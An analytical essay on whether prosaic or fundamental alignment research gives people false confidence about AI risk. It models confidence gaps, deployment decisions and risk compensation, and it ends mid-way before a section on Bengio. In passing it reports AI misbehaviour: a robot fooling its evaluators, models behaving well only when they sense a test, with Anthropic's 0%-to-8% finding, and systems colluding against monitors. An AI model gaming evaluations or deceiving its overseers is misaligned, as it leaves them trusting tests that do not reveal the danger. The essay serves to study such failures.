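# Testing Whether Prosaic or Fundamental Alignment Research Breeds False Confidence

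## What the two camps accuse each other of

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. Researchers share this concern but disagree about how to address it. Some experiment on the models that companies already sell. Others think those methods will fail for systems much more capable than people, and look for a new theory or design. Each camp accuses the other of making people feel safer than they are.

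### Prosaic and fundamental research

The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. According to *What just happened?* by Richard Ngo, also formerly of OpenAI, Christiano used it for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that arrives without fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. Prosaic alignment research assumes AGI of this kind and tries to make it behave as intended, mostly by experimenting on existing models. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the feedback.

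Fundamental alignment research starts from the belief that today's methods will not yield safe superhuman systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked for years on "agent foundations", the theory of what a goal-directed reasoner is and how it should make decisions. In 2015, MIRI researcher Nate Soares described the guiding question as what we would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. Another example is provably safe AI, which aims to build systems that designers can mathematically prove will stay within stated limits. Many such projects are unlikely to succeed but would bring very large benefits if they did.

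Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, fits neither camp well. Its researchers experiment on existing models, but the more ambitious among them wanted to reverse-engineer networks completely, which would amount to a new science. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new approach, which is to pick a "proxy task", an objective test of whether the research is helping, and use the simplest method that works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a response to safety problems in today's models. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability and complete reverse-engineering as separate agendas, so the field now includes work in both camps.

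New designs by machine-learning researchers are also hard to classify. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Like fundamental researchers, Bengio rejects today's agents, but his system's builders would still train and test neural networks. Ngo hopes for another mixture, in which a theory of intelligence helps align neural networks that companies built without one. Any comparison of the two camps depends on how one classifies these cases.

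### The charge against moonshots

Critics of moonshots say that believing in a distant solution makes people complacent about current systems. A researcher who expects a theory of safe intelligence in ten years has a reason to leave this year's models to someone else, and so does the funder who pays for the theory. Low odds of success don't disturb this complacency, because everyone accepted them at the start. Neither does a lack of results, since five years without any look much the same whether the project is on track or has already failed. A commenter on John Wentworth's December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work stays illegible for years. At its strongest, the charge is that almost no evidence can weaken the hope of a distant solution, and that pursuing it uses scarce people and money while companies release systems with known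 faults.

The DeepMind team offers some first-hand support. Its members spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into pieces a person may be able to read. They judged progress mainly by how accurately the tool reconstructed that activity and how few pieces it used. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they felt they had learned little in the first six months about whether the tool could do what they hoped, and far more once they tried it on practical tasks, where several results were poor. They concluded that researchers easily fool themselves without such tests. This is evidence about misjudging one's own progress, which a team can do without underrating the danger of AI.

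Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that safety will take layers of imperfect protection and much dull infrastructure work before and after release, and that it "will not be solved via one brilliant idea". He is directly criticizing the hope that an AI scientist will find that idea for us, which some people at the companies hold as well as some theorists. People who care mostly about present social harms make a related complaint. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) cites researchers who hold that speculative risks "distract" from concrete ones, an objection that applies to all work on AI takeover, including much prosaic work.

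In *Prometheus's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer Prometheus describes the comfort of working on alignment. Starting that work silenced a habitual worry about not doing enough, and Prometheus "finally felt content"; two months later ChatGPT came out. Any job in alignment could provide that feeling, which counts against the view that only theorists enjoy it.

### The charge against prosaic research

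Critics of prosaic research argue that human feedback works where people can judge a model's output, and that people will lose this ability as systems surpass them. A company whose current model is polite and hard to misuse may have good evidence about that model but hardly any about a superhuman successor. The critics accuse leaders of overlooking this difference and inferring that, because familiar methods have solved one problem after another, they will also solve the next.

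Joe Rogero made much of this accusation in the title of an April 2025 post, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. In June 2025 he advised engineers against working at a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable models), arguing that most safety work there enables or excuses further scaling and does not address the hard problems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic who says financial incentives turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

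Ngo criticises what he calls "pragmatic alignment", a habit of accepting almost any argument that a piece of work would make AGI go better, while hardly ever calling out people who abused such arguments. In his account of the field's history, this habit helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push towards AGI in the name of safety. One of his examples is WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Colleagues at OpenAI justified it partly as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and much of its code was then used for ChatGPT. Ngo was there, but he relies partly on memory and on what others told him. He is also not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

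Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on the hard question of how to get a model to reveal what it knows when its sensors may be unreliable. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems, produces some small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Anyone can see that Bob has results, even though their effect on human survival is hard to measure. If this happens across a field, most of its researchers end up on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter.

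Wentworth adds that individual researchers flinch away from the hard part of the problem. In his account, they see no way to make progress on it, turn to something easier, and only afterwards find a reason for doing so. He also applies the selection argument to companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race and needs a safety strategy listens to two thinkers and adopts the one whose views are easier to reconcile with racing. As a remedy, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience do see ways to make progress on the hard part.

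Wentworth takes it as given that most of the field is searching in the wrong place, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and apologises for speculating about other people's thinking. He also concedes that under his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. This concession matters because, although selection explains why the field would look as it does, the field would look the same if Bob were right.

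### Dai's argument about legible problems

The most careful version of the charge against prosaic research does not assume bad motives. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, made it in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published on the forum LessWrong in November 2025. He wrote the post because he was puzzled that he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to do such work.

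Dai first distinguishes legible problems from illegible ones. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem looks unsolved. Dai's examples include a model that announces a wish to exterminate humanity or helps with terrorism on request. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to grasp or hidden in a common blind spot, and leaders may well deploy an AI in spite of it. Dai's *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* lists candidates, including the likelihood that advanced technology favours attackers over defenders and the question of whether AI systems will be good at philosophy.

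On this view, legible problems hold deployment back, so solving them brings it forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative expected value, much like work on making AI more capable. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then delay deployment until it is solved.

Dai's argument applies only when an unsolved legible problem, rather than a lack of capability, is delaying deployment. Dai gives no formula, but a simple one shows why. Let *C* be the date when AI is capable enough to deploy, *L* the date when researchers solve the last legible problem, and *I* the date when they solve the last illegible one. Leaders deploy at *D* = max(*C*, *L*), and things go well only if *I* is no later than *D*. Faster work on legible problems makes *L* earlier. If *L* is later than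 *C*, deployment also comes earlier, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Otherwise, the deployment date doesn't change, and solving the legible problem is pure gain.

Dai's argument also differs from the usual complaint about complacency. The leaders Dai describes can be right about every problem they examine. Their mistake is to assume that the problems they can see are the only ones. Dai suggested in the discussion that this mistake may be the most important illegible problem.

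How much of this criticism applies to prosaic research depends on what counts as legible. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* said that alignment work at the companies is "almost by definition" work on legible problems, except when people use their position there to explain the illegible ones. A participant in the original discussion doubted that the camps divide so neatly. Many prosaic researchers believe they work on problems that executives do not yet see, and expect those problems to become obvious as AI grows more capable. If they are right about the executives, Dai's logic favours a good part of their work.

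The first main objection is that leaders will not wait to solve the safety problems they can see before deploying an AI. A sceptical commenter called the premise that they will wait "the halt assumption", and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected competition to force the release of a system even if someone had clearly shown that it carried a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third argued that without Carlsmith, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

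Dai replied that one can swap "legible safety problems" for "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment" and keep the conclusion. The logic then holds, but if few safety problems ever delay a release, the argument condemns little, and perhaps nothing that most prosaic researchers do. The objection also undermines Dai's remedy, because explaining more problems to leaders does not help if they ignore the ones they can already see. The same commenter described a world in which the halt assumption is false and legible problems are mostly the important ones. In that world, Dai's post would draw scarce talent away from urgent work and towards "fruitless navel-gazing", which is the same charge made against moonshots. The commenter did not claim that we live in that world, only that it would be good to gather evidence.

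Wentworth made the second objection, although he shares Dai's low opinion of much prosaic work. He worries little about unfounded confidence and more that methods such as human feedback make the illegible problems worse. Dai's argument made him wary because its form is that nobody should make a plainly good change if people will respond badly to it. The same reasoning could be used against seat belts. The standard reply, which Wentworth reported without quite endorsing, is that "good things are good" and that one should fix the bad response.

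Dai replied that people who build more capable AI can also say that good things are good, since everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. Wentworth thought the cases differ because capabilities research directly builds something dangerous. Dai pointed out that even then, harm follows only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and that a theoretical advance may not involve building anything. Dai's parallel is an argument against dismissing indirect effects in principle. It doesn't show that the indirect effect of safety work is large, and Wentworth's heuristic still holds if that effect is small.

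### The same suspicion on both sides

In the discussion of DeepMind's pivot under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo complained that most of the field seemed to have given up on solving misalignment and settled for marginal gains, and he defended research driven by open-ended curiosity. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, objected that some people simply believe marginal work can reduce the risk substantially, as it has produced most progress elsewhere. Dai, who criticizes theorists too, objected to Ngo that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that got humanity into its present trouble, and that researchers who follow it without a strategy can do net harm. Großmann thinks both camps wrongly assume that the alignment problem can be solved once and for all. MIRI, for example, wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

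Both camps have also been accused of self-interest. In the debate that followed Rogero's advice to engineers, one participant argued that people have non-technical reasons to believe ordinary deep learning will solve alignment, because the belief lets them take enjoyable, well-paid, prestigious jobs without guilt. He therefore presumed that most people who hold the belief do so because it is convenient. A defender of laboratory work called this selective cynicism. He had heard the same argument made against theorists, who were said to be escaping a hard, competitive field for pleasant research jobs at nonprofits, and he found it unconvincing in both cases.

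The two engaged more with each other's arguments when they turned to numbers. The defender supposed a 20% chance that the laboratories align a superintelligence, and said that raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person. His opponent granted the 20% and supposed that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would succeed with 80% probability. If success by either group is enough and the two chances are independent, the overall chance of success is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* is the laboratories' chance and *q* is the nonprofits'. Work that adds 0.01 percentage points to *p* then does net harm if it shortens the time available enough to lower *q* by more than 0.01 × (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.0025 points. The defender, however, thought hands-off theory was almost sure to fail. If *q* is 5%, the threshold rises to about 0.012 points, nearly five times as high.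 They disagree here about the prospects of theory and how much one more researcher speeds up AI development, and neither depends on why anyone took a job.

Researchers would have a motive to believe what is comfortable whether the belief were true or false, so finding that motive barely changes the odds that the belief is true. It is even weaker evidence about other people's confidence, since a sincere theorist can falsely reassure a funder and an ambitious company employee can publish a result that alarms everyone.

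Something like the latter happened at Anthropic in 2025. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% when Jack Lindsey's interpretability team suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested. Prosaic research at one company, under one set of incentives, produced both the reassuring figure and the evidence against it. Whether such work leaves people too confident on balance depends on what they came to believe after reading the results and what the companies then did.

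## What false confidence is and what each charge predicts

A person has false confidence when they believe a danger is smaller than the evidence supports. Let *p* be the warranted risk, the probability of catastrophe that the available evidence supports, and *q* the stated risk, the probability that the person reports. The confidence gap is *G* = *p* − *q*, which is positive for false confidence and negative for exaggerated alarm. Research breeds false confidence if it makes *G* larger than it would otherwise have been.

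A fall in stated risk therefore doesn't show by itself whether false confidence has grown. Suppose a new technique lowers the warranted risk of a system from 20% to 16%, and the company's leaders lower their own estimate from 15% to 8%. They are right that the technique made the system safer, but they are now more overconfident, because their estimate was 5 points too low before and is 8 points too low now. If they had lowered their estimate to 12% instead, it would be only 4 points too low.

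The same arithmetic applies to real changes of mind. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. That is a fall of 38.5 points between the midpoints. If the evidence justified a fall of 40 points, his gap shrank by 1.5 points. If it justified a fall of 10, the gap grew by 28.5. We can't tell which happened from the two estimates alone.

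Alarming research can narrow the gap between warranted and stated risk. If a better test exposes hidden misbehaviour, warranted risk might rise from 20% to 30% and stated risk from 15% to 28%. *G* would then fall from 5 points to 2.

Measuring false confidence as a difference rather than a ratio occasionally matters. If warranted risk falls from 20% to 10% and stated risk falls from 15% to 6%, the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the ratio of warranted to stated risk rises from 1.33 to 1.67. A study that reports only the ratio could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the same data. The difference is more useful here because it is easier to convert into expected losses.

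### Why warranted risk is hard to pin down

People can report *q*, but nobody can measure *p* directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, a monthly rate at which it happens if it has not happened already. A cumulative hazard *H* gives a probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), so a hazard of 1% a month adds up over a year to 0.12, or a probability of about 11%. Researchers could calculate the fall in *p* if they knew how much a year of safety work cuts the hazard, but according to the paper, nobody has measured this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones, which is encouraging but doesn't give regulators a figure they can use.

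Modellers use judgement where measurements are missing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a year of safety research as multiplying the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Gan chose the productivity of research to make the model reproduce a 40% chance of catastrophe under one regulatory scenario, and took the 40% from the judgement of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Gan reasonably calls the numbers illustrative, but anyone who used the result as *p* would be comparing one person's stated risk with another's.

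A developer could also describe each safeguard accurately and still have a large confidence gap if the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all three to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1%. If one cause makes all three fail together, the chance is 10%, and a developer who multiplied the three probabilities would have underestimated it by a factor of a hundred. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) looks for such common causes across alignment techniques. Its candidates include a sudden jump in capability, AI systems that collude against the systems monitoring them, and tasks whose results are about as hard to evaluate as to produce.

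Warranted risk, *p*, also changes during the research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes the safety range, which technical safety research extends, from the capability frontier, which AI development as a whole pushes forward. If the frontier moves faster than the safety range, *p* can rise even in a year of excellent safety work. A leader who estimates the risk at 15% in both January and December may then underestimate it by more in December, without having become more optimistic. The safety research did not cause this false confidence.

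Two methods partly get around the problem. An experimenter can give some people a reassuring message that contains no real evidence, such as news that a project with no results has a new name. The message doesn't change the warranted risk, so any fall in stated risk widens the gap by the same amount. An experimenter can also compare forecasts with outcomes for events that happen often enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Neither method yields a warranted probability of extinction, and being well calibrated about jailbreaks doesn't guarantee being well calibrated about superintelligence. Both methods also require *p* and *q* to refer to the same event, system and period. Otherwise, an engineer who calls this year's model safe may not actually disagree with a theorist who puts the danger over the century at 50%.

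### From belief to conduct

A mistaken belief does harm only when someone acts on it. Let *e* be the chance that a company deploys the system, and *p* the warranted risk if it does. Total risk is then *e* × *p*. Suppose the company had an even chance of deploying before the technique lowered *p* from 20% to 16%. Total risk was then 0.5 × 20% = 10%. If the technique also raises the chance of deployment to 0.7, total risk rises to 0.7 × 16% = 11.2%, even though the system itself is safer. The break-even value of *e* is 0.5 × 20/16 = 0.625, since increasing the chance of deployment by a quarter cancels a reduction of a fifth in *p*. In general, total risk rises when *e* increases by a larger factor than *p* falls.

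Safety engineers have long reasoned this way. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, with multiplication indicating only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can lower the hazard by storing less dangerous chemicals, or lower the exposure by being farther from a town. Deployment is a rough proxy for exposure, because a sufficiently capable model could do damage during training or testing. For such a model, *e* should also include the decision to start training.

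*e* might rise because the system really is safer or because leaders believe it is safer than it is, and only the second is false confidence. For simplicity, the example assumes that each one-point fall in stated risk adds the same amount to the chance of deployment. A 7-point fall in *q* added 0.2. Had the leaders lowered their estimate by only the 4 points that the evidence justified, the chance of deployment would have risen to about 0.61 and total risk would have fallen slightly, to 9.8%. The extra 3-point fall therefore made a helpful technique harmful. If leaders had responded strongly enough to each point, the benefit would have disappeared even with perfectly calibrated estimates.

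A charge of harmful false confidence is therefore true only if the research lowers someone's stated estimate of risk (belief), the estimate falls further than the evidence supports (warrant), and people behave more dangerously as a result (conduct). Most arguments between the camps address one of these conditions and assume the other two. Evidence that executives quote safety research in interviews supports belief, and a list of ways human feedback might fail supports warrant, but neither shows that anyone released a model sooner.

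The conduct link differs between the charges. Critics of prosaic research say that it raises *e*, because companies release what they would otherwise have held back. Critics of moonshots mostly say that hope for a distant solution keeps *p* high, because people neglect work that would have lowered it. If that work would have cut *p* from 20% to 16%, and *e* stays at 0.5, total risk is 10% instead of 8%. No release date has changed, so a study of releases alone would miss the harm. Measuring it requires knowing what people would otherwise have worked on and funded, which is harder to establish than a date.

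It also matters whose belief changes. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, focus on "deployment decision-makers", such as senior staff at AI companies and regulators. An average over all of them could mislead. If the average stated risk among five developers stays at 15% while the least worried developer's estimate falls from 10% to 4%, the one most likely to press ahead has less reason to wait. Some safety research supplies a shared and accurate picture of the danger, which would help by bringing such outliers' estimates closer to the rest.

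### Three routes to a false sense of security

Guest and colleagues wrote for governments and foundations that fund alignment work, and they strongly support that work. Their false-sense-of-security problem is that the work may still lead people to underrate the risk and skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. They describe three ways this could happen.

The simplest route to false confidence is to misjudge the system at hand. One robot being trained to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A more capable system might deliberately behave well during training so it can pursue other goals after release. In 2023 Guest and colleagues called that possibility hypothetical, but Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since made it less so. Misuse can also surprise developers. Microsoft had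 to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after internet users got it to post abuse.

Research that works can also create false confidence. A technique may remove almost all the danger from existing systems and then fail on more capable ones, while society concludes that AI is safe in general and drops plans for regulation. Guest and colleagues give the example of the Bing chatbot known as Sydney, whose hostile behaviour alarmed the public in 2023. Microsoft could apparently have made it better behaved with human feedback. They suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not, since the episode spread awareness of alignment problems and did little harm. This suggestion depends on a guess about how the public would have reacted to a politer chatbot, but it illustrates the simplest form of the charge against prosaic research, in which an honest developer uses a successful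 technique and people draw the wrong conclusion about future systems.

Their remaining route is safety-washing, work that a developer does mainly to appear safe. This doesn't require the developer to be mistaken. Its leaders' own gap can be zero while customers and regulators have a large one, which a survey of company staff would miss. In a footnote, Guest and colleagues add the case of a developer who fixes one danger and forgets the others, such as when a model refuses to help with one pathogen but not another. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* generalises that case to problems that leaders cannot see at all.

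In each of these cases, people take comfort from something they can see, whether a test, a polite chatbot or a publicised programme. Critics of moonshots are concerned about people taking comfort from a solution that does not yet exist, which Guest and colleagues do not discuss.

### The dangerous valley

Safety work can lead to a harmful release even when everyone judges the risk correctly. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. A developer keeps a very unsafe system in the laboratory, because its failure would ruin the developer too, and releases a very safe one, which benefits everyone. A system between these extremes can be safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it but not safe enough for society to gain, because other people bear most of the harm from a failure.

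Suppose a developer gains 10 units from releasing a system and loses 60 if the system fails. The developer expects to gain from releasing if the risk of failure is below 10/60, or 16.7%. Society gains 20 and loses 200, so it expects to gain only if the risk is below 20/200, or 10%. The valley lies between 10% and 16.7%. Now suppose safety research lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, and everyone estimates the risk correctly, so *p* equals *q* throughout and the confidence gap is zero. At 20%, the developer would expect to lose 2 by releasing, so it holds the system back. At 15%, it expects to gain 1 and releases the system, although society expects to lose 10. If the risk fell further to 8%, the system would leave the valley and society would expect to gain 4.

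Another developer might believe its system carries a 15% risk when the true figure is 18%. It also releases, but at the true risk it can expect to lose 0.8 units. Showing it the evidence would stop the release, but would not change the decision of the developer in the valley, which already has the evidence. We can therefore test whether false confidence caused a decision by asking whether the same people would have decided otherwise had they believed the warranted figure. Some mistaken beliefs fail this test. For example, a developer that believes the risk is 6% when it is 12% would have released at 12% anyway.

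Guest and colleagues recommend different remedies for the two problems. For a false sense of security, they recommend outside auditors, honest statements about whether a technique will work on more capable systems, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model. For the valley, they recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block a release that benefits the developer but harms everyone else. They add that a developer who is uncertain about the risk can enter the valley without noticing, in which case both problems are present.

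Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) extends the same logic. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes one feel protected, and Trammell asks how much a single, well-informed AI laboratory would do this. The laboratory chooses a level of capability *C*, given an amount of safety work *S* that others have done. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), and if it does, its utility is *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it puts on life without AI relative to catastrophe. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. In the first case, it avoids catastrophe with probability exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

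If *k* is zero, that probability is about 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the laboratory offsets every safety improvement by increasing capability. If *k* is 1, more safety work can make survival less likely. With one unit of safety work, the laboratory builds nothing and survival is certain. With two units, survival falls to 61%, and with four, to 47%. The laboratory always judges the odds correctly, but accepts more danger each time because the potential gain has grown.

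In this model, false confidence worsens the problem but does not create it. Let *k* be 1 again, and suppose the laboratory has two units of safety work but thinks it has four. It then sets *C* to 3 instead of 1, and survival falls from 61% to 22%. The laboratory believes the risk is 53% when it is 78%, a confidence gap of 25 points.

These results depend on the prize growing without limit as capability grows. Trammell points out that aviation was different. Early improvements in aircraft led to more crashes, since nobody had flown before, but passengers gain little from reckless flying, and later improvements made each flight much safer. He expects compensation to be partial in most fields. A commenter made the more basic objection that safety work can erode caution only if people are showing "meaningful restraint". If companies already develop AI as fast as they can, safety work is simply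 good. Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time, but thought this could well change. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a related result for rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer.

Restraint has since become easier to observe. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It could later relax that restraint, so there is now at least one company where the conduct link could apply.

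Competition can make companies act less safely without changing their beliefs about safety. In Gan's model, three companies take 18 months to get through the period in which AI comes to surpass human experts, though a common rule serving their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. They know the danger but race anyway, because each wants to finish first and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, and concludes that the accord's safety audits would not slow the race, because a company would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits might close a confidence gap, but the companies would race even without one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a similar situation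 chose between safe and unsafe development under different levels of risk, and falling behind a rival pushed them towards unsafe choices. A company that rushes to release a model after a good safety result may therefore have done so because a competitor was about to release one.

Multiplying *e* by *p* also assumes that every catastrophe is equally bad. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, drop that assumption. They imagine a rock climber, certain to fall, who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk helps her climb higher, so her fall will be worse. If AI is certain to fail at some point, and failures grow worse as it grows more powerful, then a safeguard that postpones the first failure does harm, even if everyone knows exactly what the safeguard does. The argument depends mostly on failure being certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply to optimists that safety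 would have to improve faster than danger grows, and that the system will always include people and institutions too fallible to achieve this. A reader who thinks there is a good chance of avoiding failure altogether can resist the conclusion. Even so, safety research can backfire without making anyone too confident, and such cases support neither camp's charge.

### What each charge predicts

Many things can lead to a risky release, so the useful predictions are those that distinguish a charge from its rivals. The table lists what each charge predicts.

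| | If moonshots breed false confidence | If prosaic research does | Use in telling the charges apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reassured | Researchers on the project, its funders, and people who hear of the plan | Company leaders, regulators and customers who see test results | Some, though many people belong to both groups |
| When | At a promise, such as a new agenda, institute or grant | At a result, such as a clean alignment assessment | High |
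| About what | Future systems | The current model, then its successors | High for the current model, low for successors |
| What they do next | Leave current systems to others, or stop asking for limits on them | Train or release sooner, or drop a safeguard | High |
| How the hope fails | The solution comes too late, never works, or does not fit the systems companies have built | The technique stops working above some level of capability, or the test missed the fault | High, but only after the event |
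| General optimism about AI risk | Rises | Rises | None |
| Faster releases across the industry | Possible | Expected | None, since competition would also cause them |
| Believers profit from their belief | Yes | Yes | None |

Timing is the most useful row because promises and results usually have different dates. If a funder's stated estimate of risk falls when a theoretical institute opens and does not change when its first papers appear, the promise reassured the funder. If a company's leaders become less worried in the week that a test finds no problems, the result is the more likely cause. Timing alone cannot establish the cause, because a new model often arrives in the same month as better tests, more revenue and a competitor's announcement.

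Yoshua Bengio's change of mind shows how the table's rows apply to a real case. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because new research, the Scientist AI programme at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. His reassurance came largely from a promise and concerned future systems, as critics of moonshots would predict. Critics of the programme expect it to fail in the way the table describes. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio that April, they think the design would be less solid in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter.

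However, Bengio's greater hope for a distant solution had not made him relaxed about current systems. In the same interview, he called it absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors, which is what the leading companies are trying to do. His hope seems to have given him an argument for restraint, since there is now something to wait for. But Bengio is one unusually outspoken person, and the people who fund or merely hear about Scientist AI may react differently.

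Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, fits the other column better. He told Transformer that he had left his job in AI safety because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, as he thinks current strategies will suffice. He cited the results so far, saying that models trained on human text understand human values fairly well and that progress has been smooth enough for developers to learn from their mistakes. His estimate of the risk fell and he acted on it, though by changing careers rather than releasing a model. His former colleagues dispute whether the warrant link holds. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet. If Garriga-Alonso is right, his stated risk fell because the warranted risk fell, but if Leike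 is right about what comes next, Garriga-Alonso has generalised from models on which the methods work to models on which nobody has tried them.

These two cases also show why general optimism is useless as evidence. Both men became more hopeful at about the same time, and a survey that recorded only their lower estimates would not show whether each man's hope rested on a promise, a result, or a sound reading of the evidence.

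### What would count against each charge

The charge against moonshots would be weakened if people who learn about a promising long-term project did not lower their stated estimates of risk, or if they lowered them but supported work on current systems as much as before. Some of the most committed theorists already fit the charge badly. MIRI, for example, is not complacent, since it has called for a halt to AI development. A defender of the charge can reply that the complacency lies with funders and bystanders, or that MIRI became alarmed only after its own hopes had failed. If the second reply is right, the former backers of a large moonshot should state higher risks or return to urgent work when it closes. If they do neither, their hope for the moonshot was probably not what had kept them from urgent work.

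The strongest evidence against the charge concerning prosaic research would be companies releasing on the same date whatever their tests show, because good results could not then have brought any release forward. This would be grim news about the companies, and it would also contradict the halt assumption behind Dai's argument. The charge would be weaker, too, if leaders' estimates after a clean assessment proved about right when compared with later failures, since the warrant link would then be missing. Prosaic research that turns up bad news and delays a release would also count against the charge. One such case would not outweigh many reassuring ones, so researchers would need to judge the balance over a fair sample of results, including those a company would rather not publish.

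False confidence is easier to document in prosaic research than in fundamental research. Alignment assessments and model releases have dates, so there is a record when a model passes a test and later misbehaves. The promise of fundamental research is vague, the neglect it may cause is invisible, and its failure might take decades to establish. Critics of prosaic research will therefore find confirming cases more easily even if both kinds of research mislead people equally, and the lack of recorded cases against fundamental research is weak evidence that it is harmless.

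Evidence against one charge also doesn't support the other, because both could be true of the same person, or both could be false. If the evidence warrants a risk estimate of 20%, someone might subtract 4 points for a theory they expect to be developed and 3 for this year's test results, and arrive at 13%. Both charges would be false if stated risks have fallen no further than the evidence allows, or if people have become too confident for reasons unrelated to safety research, such as several years in which powerful models caused no catastrophe.

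## Risk estimates stated before and after research results

To accuse someone of false confidence, we first need to know what they believe, and public statements about the danger are the easiest evidence to collect. These are most useful when the same person answers the same question twice and gives a reason for any change, but few public statements meet that standard. People who say they changed their minds usually name a cause, but only some give numbers, and those who do often answer a different question the second time.

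Grace and colleagues' survey of 1,580 AI researchers in 2024 gives a rough baseline. The respondents were mostly academics who had presented papers at large conferences and had no ties to a company. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. One survey can't show a change in estimates, and this one predates most of the results and incidents that people have cited since. But it does show that worry was common among researchers who mostly did not work on alignment, so an alignment researcher's estimate of 10% would not be unusually low or high.

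### Bengio's new hope

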